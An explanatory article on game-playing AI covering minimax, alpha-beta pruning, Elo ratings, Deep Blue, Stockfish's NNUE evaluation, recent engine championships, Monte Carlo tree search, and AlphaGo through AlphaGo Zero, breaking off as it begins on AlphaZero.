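# Game-playing and search-based AI, from chess to Diplomacy

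## Basic terms: game trees, values and ratings

Game-playing AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that builds programs to play games, including board games such as chess and Go, card games, video games and games of negotiation. Much of it uses search, which means examining future positions before choosing a move. The mathematician Claude Shannon set out the basic design in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Programs now beat the best human players at chess, Go, poker and many other games. Most of these programs are engines, which are built to play one game or a small family of games. In autumn 2026, language models, which are general-purpose models trained on text, also finished NetHack and Minecraft, although nobody had built them specifically for these two long video games.

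Shannon conceded that computer chess might have no practical importance. He chose it because its rules and goal are sharply defined, and because it is neither trivial nor too hard to solve. He hoped a solution would act as a "wedge" in solving other problems, including translation, logical deduction and telephone call routing.

### Positions, moves and information

A position is everything about the current state of a game that affects what can happen next. For chess, Shannon's definition includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because of the fifty-move drawing rule. It also includes whether the kings and rooks have moved, which decides whether castling is still possible, and the last move played, which decides whether a special pawn capture called en passant is available. A legal move is one the rules allow in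 a given position, and playing it produces a new position.

A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Chess is zero-sum if a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In Diplomacy, a board game of alliances for seven players, two players can both gain at the expense of a third, so much of the reasoning below does not apply to it.

In a game of perfect information, every player knows the whole position and everything that has happened so far. In a game with hidden information, some player cannot see facts that affect the game, such as an opponent's cards. A game can involve chance with or without hidden information. Backgammon has dice but no hidden information, Stratego has pieces whose identity is hidden from the opponent but no dice, and poker has both chance and hidden cards. Chess, checkers and Go have neither.

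In games like these last three, with two players, no chance, perfect information and a guaranteed end, every position belongs to exactly one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Shannon took this theorem from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. It gives no method for finding a position's class, but sometimes a simple argument can rule one out. For example, Shannon considered chess with an added rule that lets a player pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, so Black has no winning move either. White can therefore always get at least a draw. This argument does not apply to real chess, where passing is illegal.

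### Working backwards through a tree

A game tree consists of all the positions reachable from a starting position, joined by the legal moves between them. The tree below is two plies deep, where a ply is one move by one player. White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. Each position at the bottom, called a leaf, has a numerical rating, and higher ratings are better for White.

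```
                    White to move
          /               |               \
       move A          move B          move C
      /  |  \         /  |  \         /  |  \
    +3  +1  +4      +9  -7  +8      -6   0  +2
```

The calculation starts at the leaves. If White plays A, Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth +1. By the same reasoning, B is worth −7 and C is worth −6. White therefore plays A, which has the largest value, and the starting position is also worth +1. (Shannon's own example has the same three minima.) Move B leads to the best leaf, +9, and has the highest average, but Black chooses the reply, and a competent Black will never allow the +9.

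This procedure is called minimax because it finds the minimum value over Black's replies to each of White's moves, then takes the maximum of those minimums. In a deeper tree, the two operations alternate level by level from the leaves up to the root. Passing values up the tree this way is called backing them up.

When dice or a shuffled deck determine what happens next, the program averages the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a fair coin, instead of Black, chose between the leaves +9 and −7, that branch would be worth +1. Hidden information is harder to handle. A poker player cannot tell which of many positions the game is in and has to choose one way of playing for all the positions that look alike, so backing up values one position at a time no longer works.

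### Why nobody can search the whole tree

In principle, minimax can play chess perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, marking each ending as a win, draw or loss, and backing the results up to the first move. In practice, the tree is too large to search in full. If each position offers *b* legal moves (the branching factor) and a game lasts *d* plies, the tree contains about *b* to the power *d* lines of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Go program AlphaGo, gives *b* and *d* as about 35 and 80 for chess and about 250 and 150 for Go. Checkers has a very low branching factor because captures are compulsory.

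| Game | Branching factor | Length in plies | Lines of play | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 2.8 | 70 | 10³¹ | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Chess | 35 | 80 | 10¹²³ | 10⁴⁴ |
| Go (19 × 19 board) | 250 | 150 | 10³⁶⁰ | 10¹⁷⁰ |

These are rough estimates, and different assumptions about the length of a game shift the fourth column by many powers of ten, though this makes little practical difference. Shannon assumed 30 legal moves per position and games of 40 moves by each side, which gave 10¹²⁰ lines for chess. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, although his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

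The last column is much smaller than the previous one because many different move orders lead to the same position. A program that stores each position's result need not work it out again, so the number of positions is often the better guide to what is feasible. At a billion positions a second, one machine would get through every checkers position in about 16,000 years, and a few thousand machines would need only years. For chess, one machine would need around 3 × 10²⁷ years. Shannon considered a complete "dictionary" of chess positions, listing the right move for each, and dismissed it for this reason.

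### Two kinds of shortcut

No program can search the whole tree, so every strong one skips most of it. Silver and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A program can stop searching before the end of the game, which makes the tree shallower, or it can ignore most of the legal moves, which makes the tree narrower.

A search that stops before the end of the game needs a number for each leaf. The value of a position is the expected result from it, given how play continues, and an evaluation function is a formula or neural network that estimates this value without playing the game out. A few games have an exact formula. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. The formula uses the pile sizes written in binary, one under another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move loses against correct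 play; otherwise that player can win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of 3. A program that uses this rule never needs to look more than one move ahead.

Chess has no such formula, so Shannon proposed an approximate one. Each side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, loses half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The score is the difference between the two sides' totals. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight and a pawn, but Black has 35 legal moves to White's 30, and all else is equal. White is ahead by 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 point in material and behind by half a point in mobility, for a total of +0.5. Shannon offered the weights only as an illustration,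 and warned that the score means little in the middle of an exchange, because a player who has just captured a queen looks far ahead until the opponent recaptures.

The definition of value includes the phrase "given how play continues" because the same position can have different values depending on who is playing. Under perfect play, a chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. Between real players, White may win a theoretically drawn position seven times in ten because Black's defence is hard to find. Silver and colleagues use separate notation for the value under perfect play and the average result when a particular player plays both sides. They ideally wanted the first, but trained their network to estimate the second, using an earlier version of their own program as the player. How closely that average can approximate the value under perfect play depends on how good the player is.

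The other shortcut uses a policy, a rule that gives each available move a probability of being played. A policy might put 60 per cent on one move, 25 per cent on another and almost nothing on the remaining thirty or so. A program can play directly from its policy with no search at all, or use it to decide where to search. Looking six plies ahead in chess with 35 moves at every turn means about 1.8 billion lines, while keeping only the three most probable moves leaves 729. However, the policy adds a second source of error because it may discard a crucial move, and the evaluation function may still misjudge the position at the end of a line. More search can make up for some of these errors, and the designers of every game-playing program have to decide how to divide computation between search and better estimates.

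### Measuring strength

Whether any of this makes a program stronger is a question about results. The usual scale is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master who designed it for the United States Chess Federation. It is a number fitted to game results, such that the difference between two players predicts their score against each other. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then for player A

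expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a player rated 100 points above the opponent. The exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, or 64 per cent. With a gap of 400 points the exponent is −1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 91 per cent. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

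An expected score equals the chance of winning only when draws do not occur. Over 100 games, 64 wins and 36 losses give a score of 64 per cent, but so do 28 wins and 72 draws. Results between strong chess engines are closer to the second pattern. Draws are very rare in Go, so Silver and colleagues could read a rating gap of 230 points as a 79 per cent chance of winning.

After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed factor times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a factor of 10, the favourite in the 100-point example gains 3.6 points for a win and drops 6.4 for a loss.

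Elo ratings have some limits that matter for programs. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, and a rating from a list of engines cannot be compared with one from a list of human players unless the two groups have played each other. Very one-sided results also give an imprecise estimate of the gap between players. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. If those opponents had all had the same rating, the formula would put AlphaGo about 1,080 points above them, and a single further loss would have lowered that estimate to about 960. Silver and colleagues also ran games in which the opponent started with four free moves. AlphaGo scored 77 per cent in those games against the program Crazy Stone, which gives a better estimate of the gap between the two. Finally, one number per player implies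 a ranking, so Elo cannot represent three players where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

### What "superhuman" means

A superhuman program is stronger than the best human players in ordinary play. The usual evidence is a match against a world champion or a rating well above every human's in the same pool. Beating a strong professional is not enough. AlphaGo defeated Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0 in October 2015, but many professionals still ranked above him, and the evidence that AlphaGo was superhuman became convincing only with its match against Lee Sedol five months later. A superhuman program is not necessarily perfect or unbeatable. Go engines far stronger than any professional have lost to players who knew how to steer them into particular kinds of position.

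Only some entries in the table below are superhuman results. The programs for checkers, Othello, chess, Go and two-player poker passed the best humans, though the date for checkers is debatable. Science News puts it at 1994, when Chinook won the world championship, but the reigning champion, Marion Tinsley, had withdrawn from that match because of illness. In StarCraft II and Diplomacy, the programs reached the upper ranks of human players but did not pass the best. NetHack and Minecraft have no opponent, and the milestone is finishing the game, which many people have done.

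The NetHack entry is a first only for language models, since specially written bots had won twice by 2020 (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026, *Beating the frontier on NetHack*). The language model won on its third attempt (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). The Minecraft run lasted 27 hours on Easy difficulty (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*).

| Game | Date | Milestone |
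|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1994 | Chinook wins the world championship |
| Chess | May 1997 | Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ |
| Othello | August 1997 | Logistello beats the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 |
| Go | March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, 4–1 |
| Poker | January 2017 | Libratus beats four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em |
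| StarCraft II | October 2019 | AlphaStar reaches Grandmaster, the top league on the public server |
| Diplomacy | November 2022 | Cicero's developers report a top-tenth finish in an online league of human players |
| NetHack | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra completes the game, the first recorded win by a language model |
| Minecraft | October 2026 | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent |

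## Chess programs: searching the tree of moves

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Stockfish, the strongest chess engine of 2026, choose their moves in much the same way. Both run minimax to a limited depth, as Shannon proposed, and speed it up with refinements that date largely from before 1980. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) describes all the chess programs of his day as in some way clones of Chess 4.5, from the late 1970s. The two engines differ most in their evaluation functions. Experts wrote Deep Blue's by hand, while Stockfish uses a neural network.

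### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move as minimax but skips many positions. Here is the two-ply tree from the previous section again. The program works from left to right, and an x marks each leaf it skips.

```
                      White to move: +1
            /                |                \
        A: +1          B: −7 or less     C: −6 or less
       /  |  \            /  |  \            /  |  \
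     +3  +1  +4         +9  −7   x         −6   x   x
```

The program examines all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +1. It then turns to B. The first reply is worth +9, but Black may have a better one. The second is worth −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or less after B, whatever the third reply is worth. White can already get +1 from A, so the program can skip the third reply without changing its choice of move. The first reply to C is worth −6, which is also less than +1, so the program skips the other two.

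The program has examined six of the nine leaves. It has not found the exact values of B and C, but it has established that both are worse than A, which is enough to choose a move. Hsu explains the method in terms of refutations: one good reply is enough to rule out a bad move, and human players have always reasoned this way.

In deeper trees the same argument works for both players. The program keeps two numbers as it searches: alpha, the result White can already be sure of, and beta, the result Black can hold White to. Suppose Black has a reply that holds White to +1, and the program is now examining a second one. As soon as it finds a White answer worth +5, it can stop examining the second reply, because Black would prefer the first.

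How many leaves the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines the moves. It would have needed only five leaves if it had looked at −7 before +9, but all nine if it had taken White's moves from worst to best, in the order B, C, A.

With perfect ordering, the program must examine 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 lines in a tree with *b* moves per position and an even depth of *d* plies. To prove that White can get at least a certain value, it needs one good move at each White turn but must check every Black reply. That leaves *b* choices on half of the plies and one on the other half, which makes *b*^(*d*/2) lines. To prove that White can get no more than that value, it must check every White move, with one good Black reply to each, which makes another *b*^(*d*/2) lines. Both sets include the line in which both sides play their best moves, so the total is one less than their sum. For the small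 tree above, the total is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

In chess, with 35 moves per position, perfect move ordering reduces a six-ply search from 1.8 billion lines to 85,749. At 12 plies, it reduces the search from 3.4 × 10¹⁸ lines to 3.7 billion. A machine checking 200 million positions a second would then finish in about 18 seconds instead of more than 500 years. Good ordering lets a program search about twice as deep in the same time.

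### Ordering, storing, extending and pruning

A program can't identify the best move before searching, so it has to estimate which moves to try first. The main technique is iterative deepening. The program searches one ply deep, then starts again and searches two plies, then three, and so on until time runs out. Each pass starts with the moves that scored best in the previous one. With good ordering, each extra ply multiplies the search time by about six, the square root of 35, so all the earlier passes together add only about a fifth to the time of the last one. The program also always has a move ready when time runs out.

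The second refinement is a table of positions the program has already searched, which saves work when a different order of moves leads to one of them again. For each position, the table holds the value, the depth of the search that produced it and the best move found. It also records whether the value is exact or, as with B and C above, only a limit. If the stored search was deep enough, the program reuses its result. Otherwise, it searches the position again, trying the stored best move first.

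A fixed depth limit may stop the search in the middle of an exchange, the case Shannon had warned about. Engines therefore continue past the limit with a quiescence search. In its simplest form, each side in turn either accepts the current evaluation or makes a capture, until one side accepts or has no captures left. According to Hsu, this was worth as much as four extra plies of ordinary search in an early measurement. Quiescence search multiplies the number of positions by only two to four, whereas four extra plies can multiply it by a thousand.

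Alpha-beta never changes the value of a search to a given depth, but modern engines, including Stockfish, also make cuts that may be wrong. In null-move pruning, the program lets the side to move pass and runs a shallower search. If that side's position is still good enough to cause a cut, the program drops the branch. This fails when passing would be better than any legal move, which happens mostly in endgames, so engines restrict it there. In late-move reductions, the program searches moves late in its ordering less deeply than the first few, and searches a move again at full depth if it looks unexpectedly good. These methods sometimes miss a strong move, but the time they save lets the program look much further ahead along the likely lines.

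### Deep Blue and its matches with Kasparov

The 1997 version of Deep Blue combined 30 IBM processors with 480 chips built only to play chess. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, according to Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed them. A general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to process one position. The whole machine averaged 200 million positions a second, about a fifth of its theoretical peak.

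The search ran in three stages. In a typical 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched these positions for four more plies, and the chips did the last four along with the quiescence search. The software on the processors handled less than 1 per cent of the positions but controlled two thirds of the depth. It also extended the search along forcing lines, sometimes to about 40 plies.

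Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 features, including pawn structure and king safety, and the team tuned their weights with help from grandmasters. Each chip first made a rough estimate and calculated the full evaluation only when it could affect the result. This saved a lot of work because a search of every legal move includes many terrible ones. By Hsu's figures, 60 to 90 per cent of positions in a 12-ply search are off balance by more than a pawn.

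| Game | February 1996, Philadelphia | May 1997, New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deep Blue wins | Kasparov wins |
| 2 | Kasparov wins | Deep Blue wins |
| 3 | Draw | Draw |
| 4 | Draw | Draw |
| 5 | Kasparov wins | Draw |
| 6 | Kasparov wins | Deep Blue wins |
| Result | Kasparov 4–2 | Deep Blue 3½–2½ |

Kasparov lost the first game of the 1996 match, the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer at normal tournament speed. The match was level after four games, but by then, Hsu writes, Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two easily. In the second game of the 1997 match, Kasparov resigned in a position where analysts soon found a line that seemed to give him a draw. In the sixth, he allowed a well-known knight sacrifice that was among Deep Blue's stored opening moves, and he resigned after 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match by one point, which is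 weak evidence over six games that it was the stronger player, and IBM never entered it in another match. Later programs can clearly outplay the world champion.

### Was Deep Blue "brute force"?

It is partly true that Deep Blue won by brute force, as people often say, meaning that it examined so many positions that it needed little knowledge of chess. Hsu began the project's predecessor, Deep Thought, partly to see what would happen if a chess machine of the early 1980s ran a thousand times faster. He also uses "brute-force" to describe a search that includes all the legal moves.

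But Hsu concluded from two computer defeats that the chip for 1997 should hold as much chess knowledge as possible, in a form the team could adjust through software, and that speed should come second. In 1984 the program Cray Blitz lost 0–4 to David Levy, a human player of comparable strength who knew how to exploit the typical weaknesses of computers, and in 1996 Kasparov beat Deep Blue in a similar way. Slides for a Hot Chips conference talk on the design include the line "Chip speed is secondary". More programming work could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead. It also changed the weights of the evaluation function between games during the 1997 match.

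A listener's report of a talk by Hsu, in the *Computer Chess Club Archives*, describes a test of the evaluation function on its own. Hsu slowed a single chip by a factor of 5 to 10, which would bring it down to between 200,000 and 500,000 positions a second, and it beat commercial programs 10–0. The account is second-hand and the sample is small, but such a result is hard to explain by speed. "Brute force" fairly describes the basic 12-ply search, but it leaves out the selective extensions and the evaluation function. The team had put most of its effort between the two matches into the evaluation function.

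### NNUE: a neural network inside a classical engine

For more than 20 years after Deep Blue, the strongest chess engines relied on hand-written evaluation. Stockfish, a free, open-source program that first appeared in 2008, took this approach furthest. Since 2013 its developers have tested proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays the new version against the old one, often for tens of thousands of games. By November 2026 Fishtest had played more than 10 billion games. Testing on this scale can detect improvements of one or two Elo points, far too small for anyone to notice by watching games.

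In 2017 AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish in a match. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Stockfish as adopting neural evaluation following that result. Stockfish's network, however, came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They had developed NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" that runs fast on ordinary processors, and volunteers adapted it for Stockfish.

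A normal network would be too slow for an engine that evaluates millions of positions a second. NNUE avoids most of the computation because a move changes very little on the board. The first Stockfish network had about 41,000 inputs for each player. Each input stands for one combination of the square of that player's king, a piece other than a king, and that piece's square. It is 1 if the combination is on the board and 0 if not. There are at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 of each player's inputs are 1. The first layer turns these inputs into 256 numbers, each a sum of the weights of the inputs that are 1.

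Calculating those sums from scratch with all the pieces on the board takes about 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. When a knight moves, only one input switches off and one switches on, so the program subtracts 256 old weights and adds 256 new ones, which takes 512 operations. When a king moves, the program has to recalculate that player's sums from scratch, because every input for that player includes the king's square. The other three layers are small enough to recalculate every time.

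The developers trained the network on millions of positions, using evaluations that an engine had produced by searching each position to a moderate depth. The network thus learned to estimate the result of such a search without doing it. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, from August 2020, gives the results of two large tests against the hand-written evaluation. In 60,000 very fast games, the NNUE version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63 per cent and a gain of about 93 Elo points. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads, the gain was about 89 points. The NNUE version was stronger even though it examined only about half as many positions per second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

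Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with each engine playing White once. According to the wiki article *Stockfish NNUE*, the engine kept its older, hand-written evaluation formula for a while. It used the neural network when material was roughly balanced and the formula, which was faster, when one side was well ahead. This combination added about 20 Elo points.

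Stockfish's developers removed its hand-written evaluation in July 2023. By then it made up about a quarter of the program's code and had almost no effect on playing strength. *Remove classical evaluation* reports three tests of 100,000 games each, in which the removal lowered the program's rating by about 2 Elo points. Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, estimates that the old evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network. The first release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in early 2024. That version had a second, smaller network for quickly evaluating positions that were easily decided.

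Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17. Its network receives direct information about which pieces are under threat, and its search corrects the network's estimates when they have proved wrong in similar positions. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 more points and dropped the small second network, which had misjudged some positions. Its training data consists of hundreds of billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a rival open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's approach.

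On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish searches more than 500 million positions a second, two and a half times Deep Blue's average. Even on old or cheap computers, which are far slower than Deep Blue was, it is stronger than any human. Most of the progress since 1997 has come from better evaluation and more selective search.

### Championships in 2025 and 2026

The main contest between engines is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where the two best engines of each season play a 100-game final. The organisers choose openings that favour one side, because strong engines would otherwise draw nearly every game. Each engine plays both sides of every opening. Stockfish has won 12 seasons in a row. The latest win was its 19th title overall, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

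| TCEC event | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Season 28 final | June–September 2025 | Stockfish 57½, Leela Chess Zero 42½ |
| Season 29 final | January–April 2026 | Stockfish 59, Reckless 41 |
| Fischer Random Double final (shuffled starting positions) | April–May 2026 | Stockfish 31½, Torch 18½ |
| Swiss 10 | October–November 2026 | Stockfish first, PlentyChess second |
| Cup 17 final | November 2026 | Stockfish 12½, Leela Chess Zero 11½ |

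Stockfish has a clear lead, but the competition behind it has changed. After Season 28, Chessdom observed that the gaps between the top engines were closing and that at least six could now compete for a place in the final. Reckless, a relative newcomer, took Leela's usual place in the next final. The order was similar in January 2026 at the other major event, the Chess.com Computer Chess Championship. After 52 games of a semifinal, Stockfish had 30 points, Torch and Reckless had 26½ each, Obsidian had 25½, PlentyChess had 24½ and Leela had 23, according to *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments* (Uski, 2026).

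Reckless, Torch, Obsidian and PlentyChess all combine alpha-beta search with a small, fast network, as Stockfish does. Leela uses a much larger network, which needs graphics cards, and examines far fewer positions. Leela lost only narrowly in the November cup, which suggests that its design is still competitive at the top.

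## Go programs: learning from self-play

The methods that made chess programs superhuman produced only weak Go programs. Two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 board. Stones never move, but a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. A player's final score is the number of points they occupy or surround, and White, who moves second, typically gets 7.5 extra points.

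One obstacle is the number of moves. With 250 legal moves per position, a six-ply alpha-beta search has to examine about 31 million lines even with perfect move ordering, compared with 85,749 in chess. The other is evaluation. All stones are alike, so counting material, as Shannon did, is little help. A position's value depends on which groups will survive and who will control each area, which can depend on stones across the board or on fights that take dozens of moves to resolve. Nobody found a good formula for evaluating this. When Silver and colleagues tested the leading Go programs for their AlphaGo paper, GNU Go, which used the older search methods, had a rating of 431. Crazy Stone, the best of the commercial programs, had 1,929, largely because it used a different kind of search.

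### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can evaluate a position without a formula by playing it out to the end many times, with fast and partly random moves, and averaging the results. Each of these quick games is a rollout. If Black wins 60 rollouts out of 100, the position is probably good for Black. Rollouts alone gave only weak amateur play, since random players often miss the one reply that matters. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the results of earlier rollouts to decide where to look next. The program repeats four steps:

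1. Selection: starting from the current position, it follows moves down the tree it has built so far, using a rule that favours moves with good results and moves it has rarely tried.
2. Expansion: when it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. Evaluation: it estimates the value of the new position, with a rollout, a neural network or both.
4. Backup: it goes back up the path, adds one to the visit count of each move and includes the new value in each move's average.

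Over thousands of repetitions, the tree grows deeper along promising lines than elsewhere. The program then usually plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, because a move with few visits can have a high average by luck.

Minimax values a position by its best reply, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages the results of all the replies it has tried. The difference shrinks as the search continues, because a growing share of its visits goes to the best replies. With a suitable rule for selecting moves and unlimited time, the search converges on perfect play.

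### The selection rule

AlphaGo and its successors use a policy network to guide the search. At each position in the tree, they select the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average value so far for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of visits to the move, and N_total is the number of visits to all the moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus that is large for moves with a high P and shrinks as a move is visited more.

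Suppose a search has made 100 visits to a position with three moves, and c is 1.1. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives this value of c for the open-source engine KataGo. The square root of 100 is 10.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | +0.20 | 1.1 × 0.60 × 10 / 81 = 0.08 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 18 | +0.10 | 1.1 × 0.30 × 10 / 19 = 0.17 | 0.27 |
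| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.05 | 1.1 × 0.10 × 10 / 3 = 0.37 | 0.32 |

Although C has the lowest probability and the worst average, the program selects it because two visits are too few to rule it out. If the next evaluation is −0.35, C's average drops to −0.15 and its total to 0.13, and the search returns to A. If the evaluation is instead +0.55, C's average rises to +0.15 and its total to 0.43, and the search stays with C.

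### AlphaGo

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, combined this search with neural networks in AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network on about 28 million positions from the games of strong human players on an internet server. It predicted the human move in 57 per cent of new positions, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier system. They also trained a much simpler policy for rollouts, which predicted only 24 per cent of human moves correctly but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.

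Predicting human moves is a different goal from winning, so the researchers copied the policy network and had the copy play about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The trained copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.

AlphaGo's last component was a value network, which served as its evaluation function. A first attempt to train it on human games failed. Consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result, so the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

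In the search, AlphaGo gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout. This version was rated 2,890 in the team's tests, compared with 2,416 for rollouts alone and 2,177 for the value network alone. The policy network trained only on human games worked better as a source of P than the stronger one trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training favoured a single best move.

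In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Experts had thought this was at least a decade away. The two also played five informal games with less thinking time, and Fan Hui won two of them. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

For the match against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, DeepMind used larger networks and trained the value network on games that AlphaGo had played with search. AlphaGo won 4–1. Hassabis (2016) writes in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that the fifth game was close until the end. Lee resigned after 280 moves.

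Two moves from the match became famous. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the experts and helped it win. In the fourth, Lee's move 78 helped him to his only victory. DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing either move at 1 in 10,000. The selection rule makes such moves hard for a program to find. With P at 0.0001 and c at 1.1, the bonus for an untried move is only 0.011 after 10,000 visits to the position, so a search will barely explore the move unless the alternatives turn out badly. AlphaGo's search still found move 37, but it may have missed move 78 for this reason.

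### AlphaGo Zero: the self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned without any human games. Its design rests on the fact that a search usually finds better moves than the policy network that guides it. The network can therefore learn from the search, and a better network then makes the next search stronger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle that starts from a network with random weights:

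1. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. For every position it records π, the share of the visits that went to each move.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Each position gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
3. Training adjusts the network, which produces both a policy p and a value v, so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z.
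4. The program uses the new network to play more games.

Training minimises the loss function

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, summed over all moves, is smallest when the policy matches the search. The third is a small penalty on large weights, where θ stands for all the network's weights and k is 0.0001.

In the example above, the network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the search finds that C is strong and ends with 480, 160 and 960 visits to the moves, π is 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The second term is then −(0.3 log 0.6 + 0.1 log 0.3 + 0.6 log 0.1), or about 1.66 with natural logarithms. It would have been 0.90 if the network's probabilities had matched π exactly. If the network gave the position a value of +0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term adds 0.8² = 0.64. Training on this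 position raises the network's probability for C and its value for the position.

AlphaGo Zero used randomness in self-play so that its games would cover more kinds of position. It added noise to the move probabilities at the root of each search, and for the first 30 moves of a game it chose each move with a probability proportional to the number of times the search had visited it. A new network replaced the current one in self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against it.

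AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program passed the level of AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. That version won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

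| Version | Human games in training | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs (Google's AI chips) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run (2017) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 result was due partly to a better network, not only to self-play. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, switching to a residual network, a type that works well with many layers, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A fairer test of the training data compared two networks of the same design, one trained on human games and the other through self-play. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the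 self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, but eventually it more often played some that were new to professionals. Such programs later changed how professionals played. Human beginners learn early about the ladder, a forced capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in training.

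### AlphaZero and the matches with Stockfish

DeepMind next removed the parts of the method that were specific to Go, producing AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected, which is not true in chess. It had also predicted only wins and losses, whereas AlphaZero predicted the expected result, including draws. AlphaZero used nearly all the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but it trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well.

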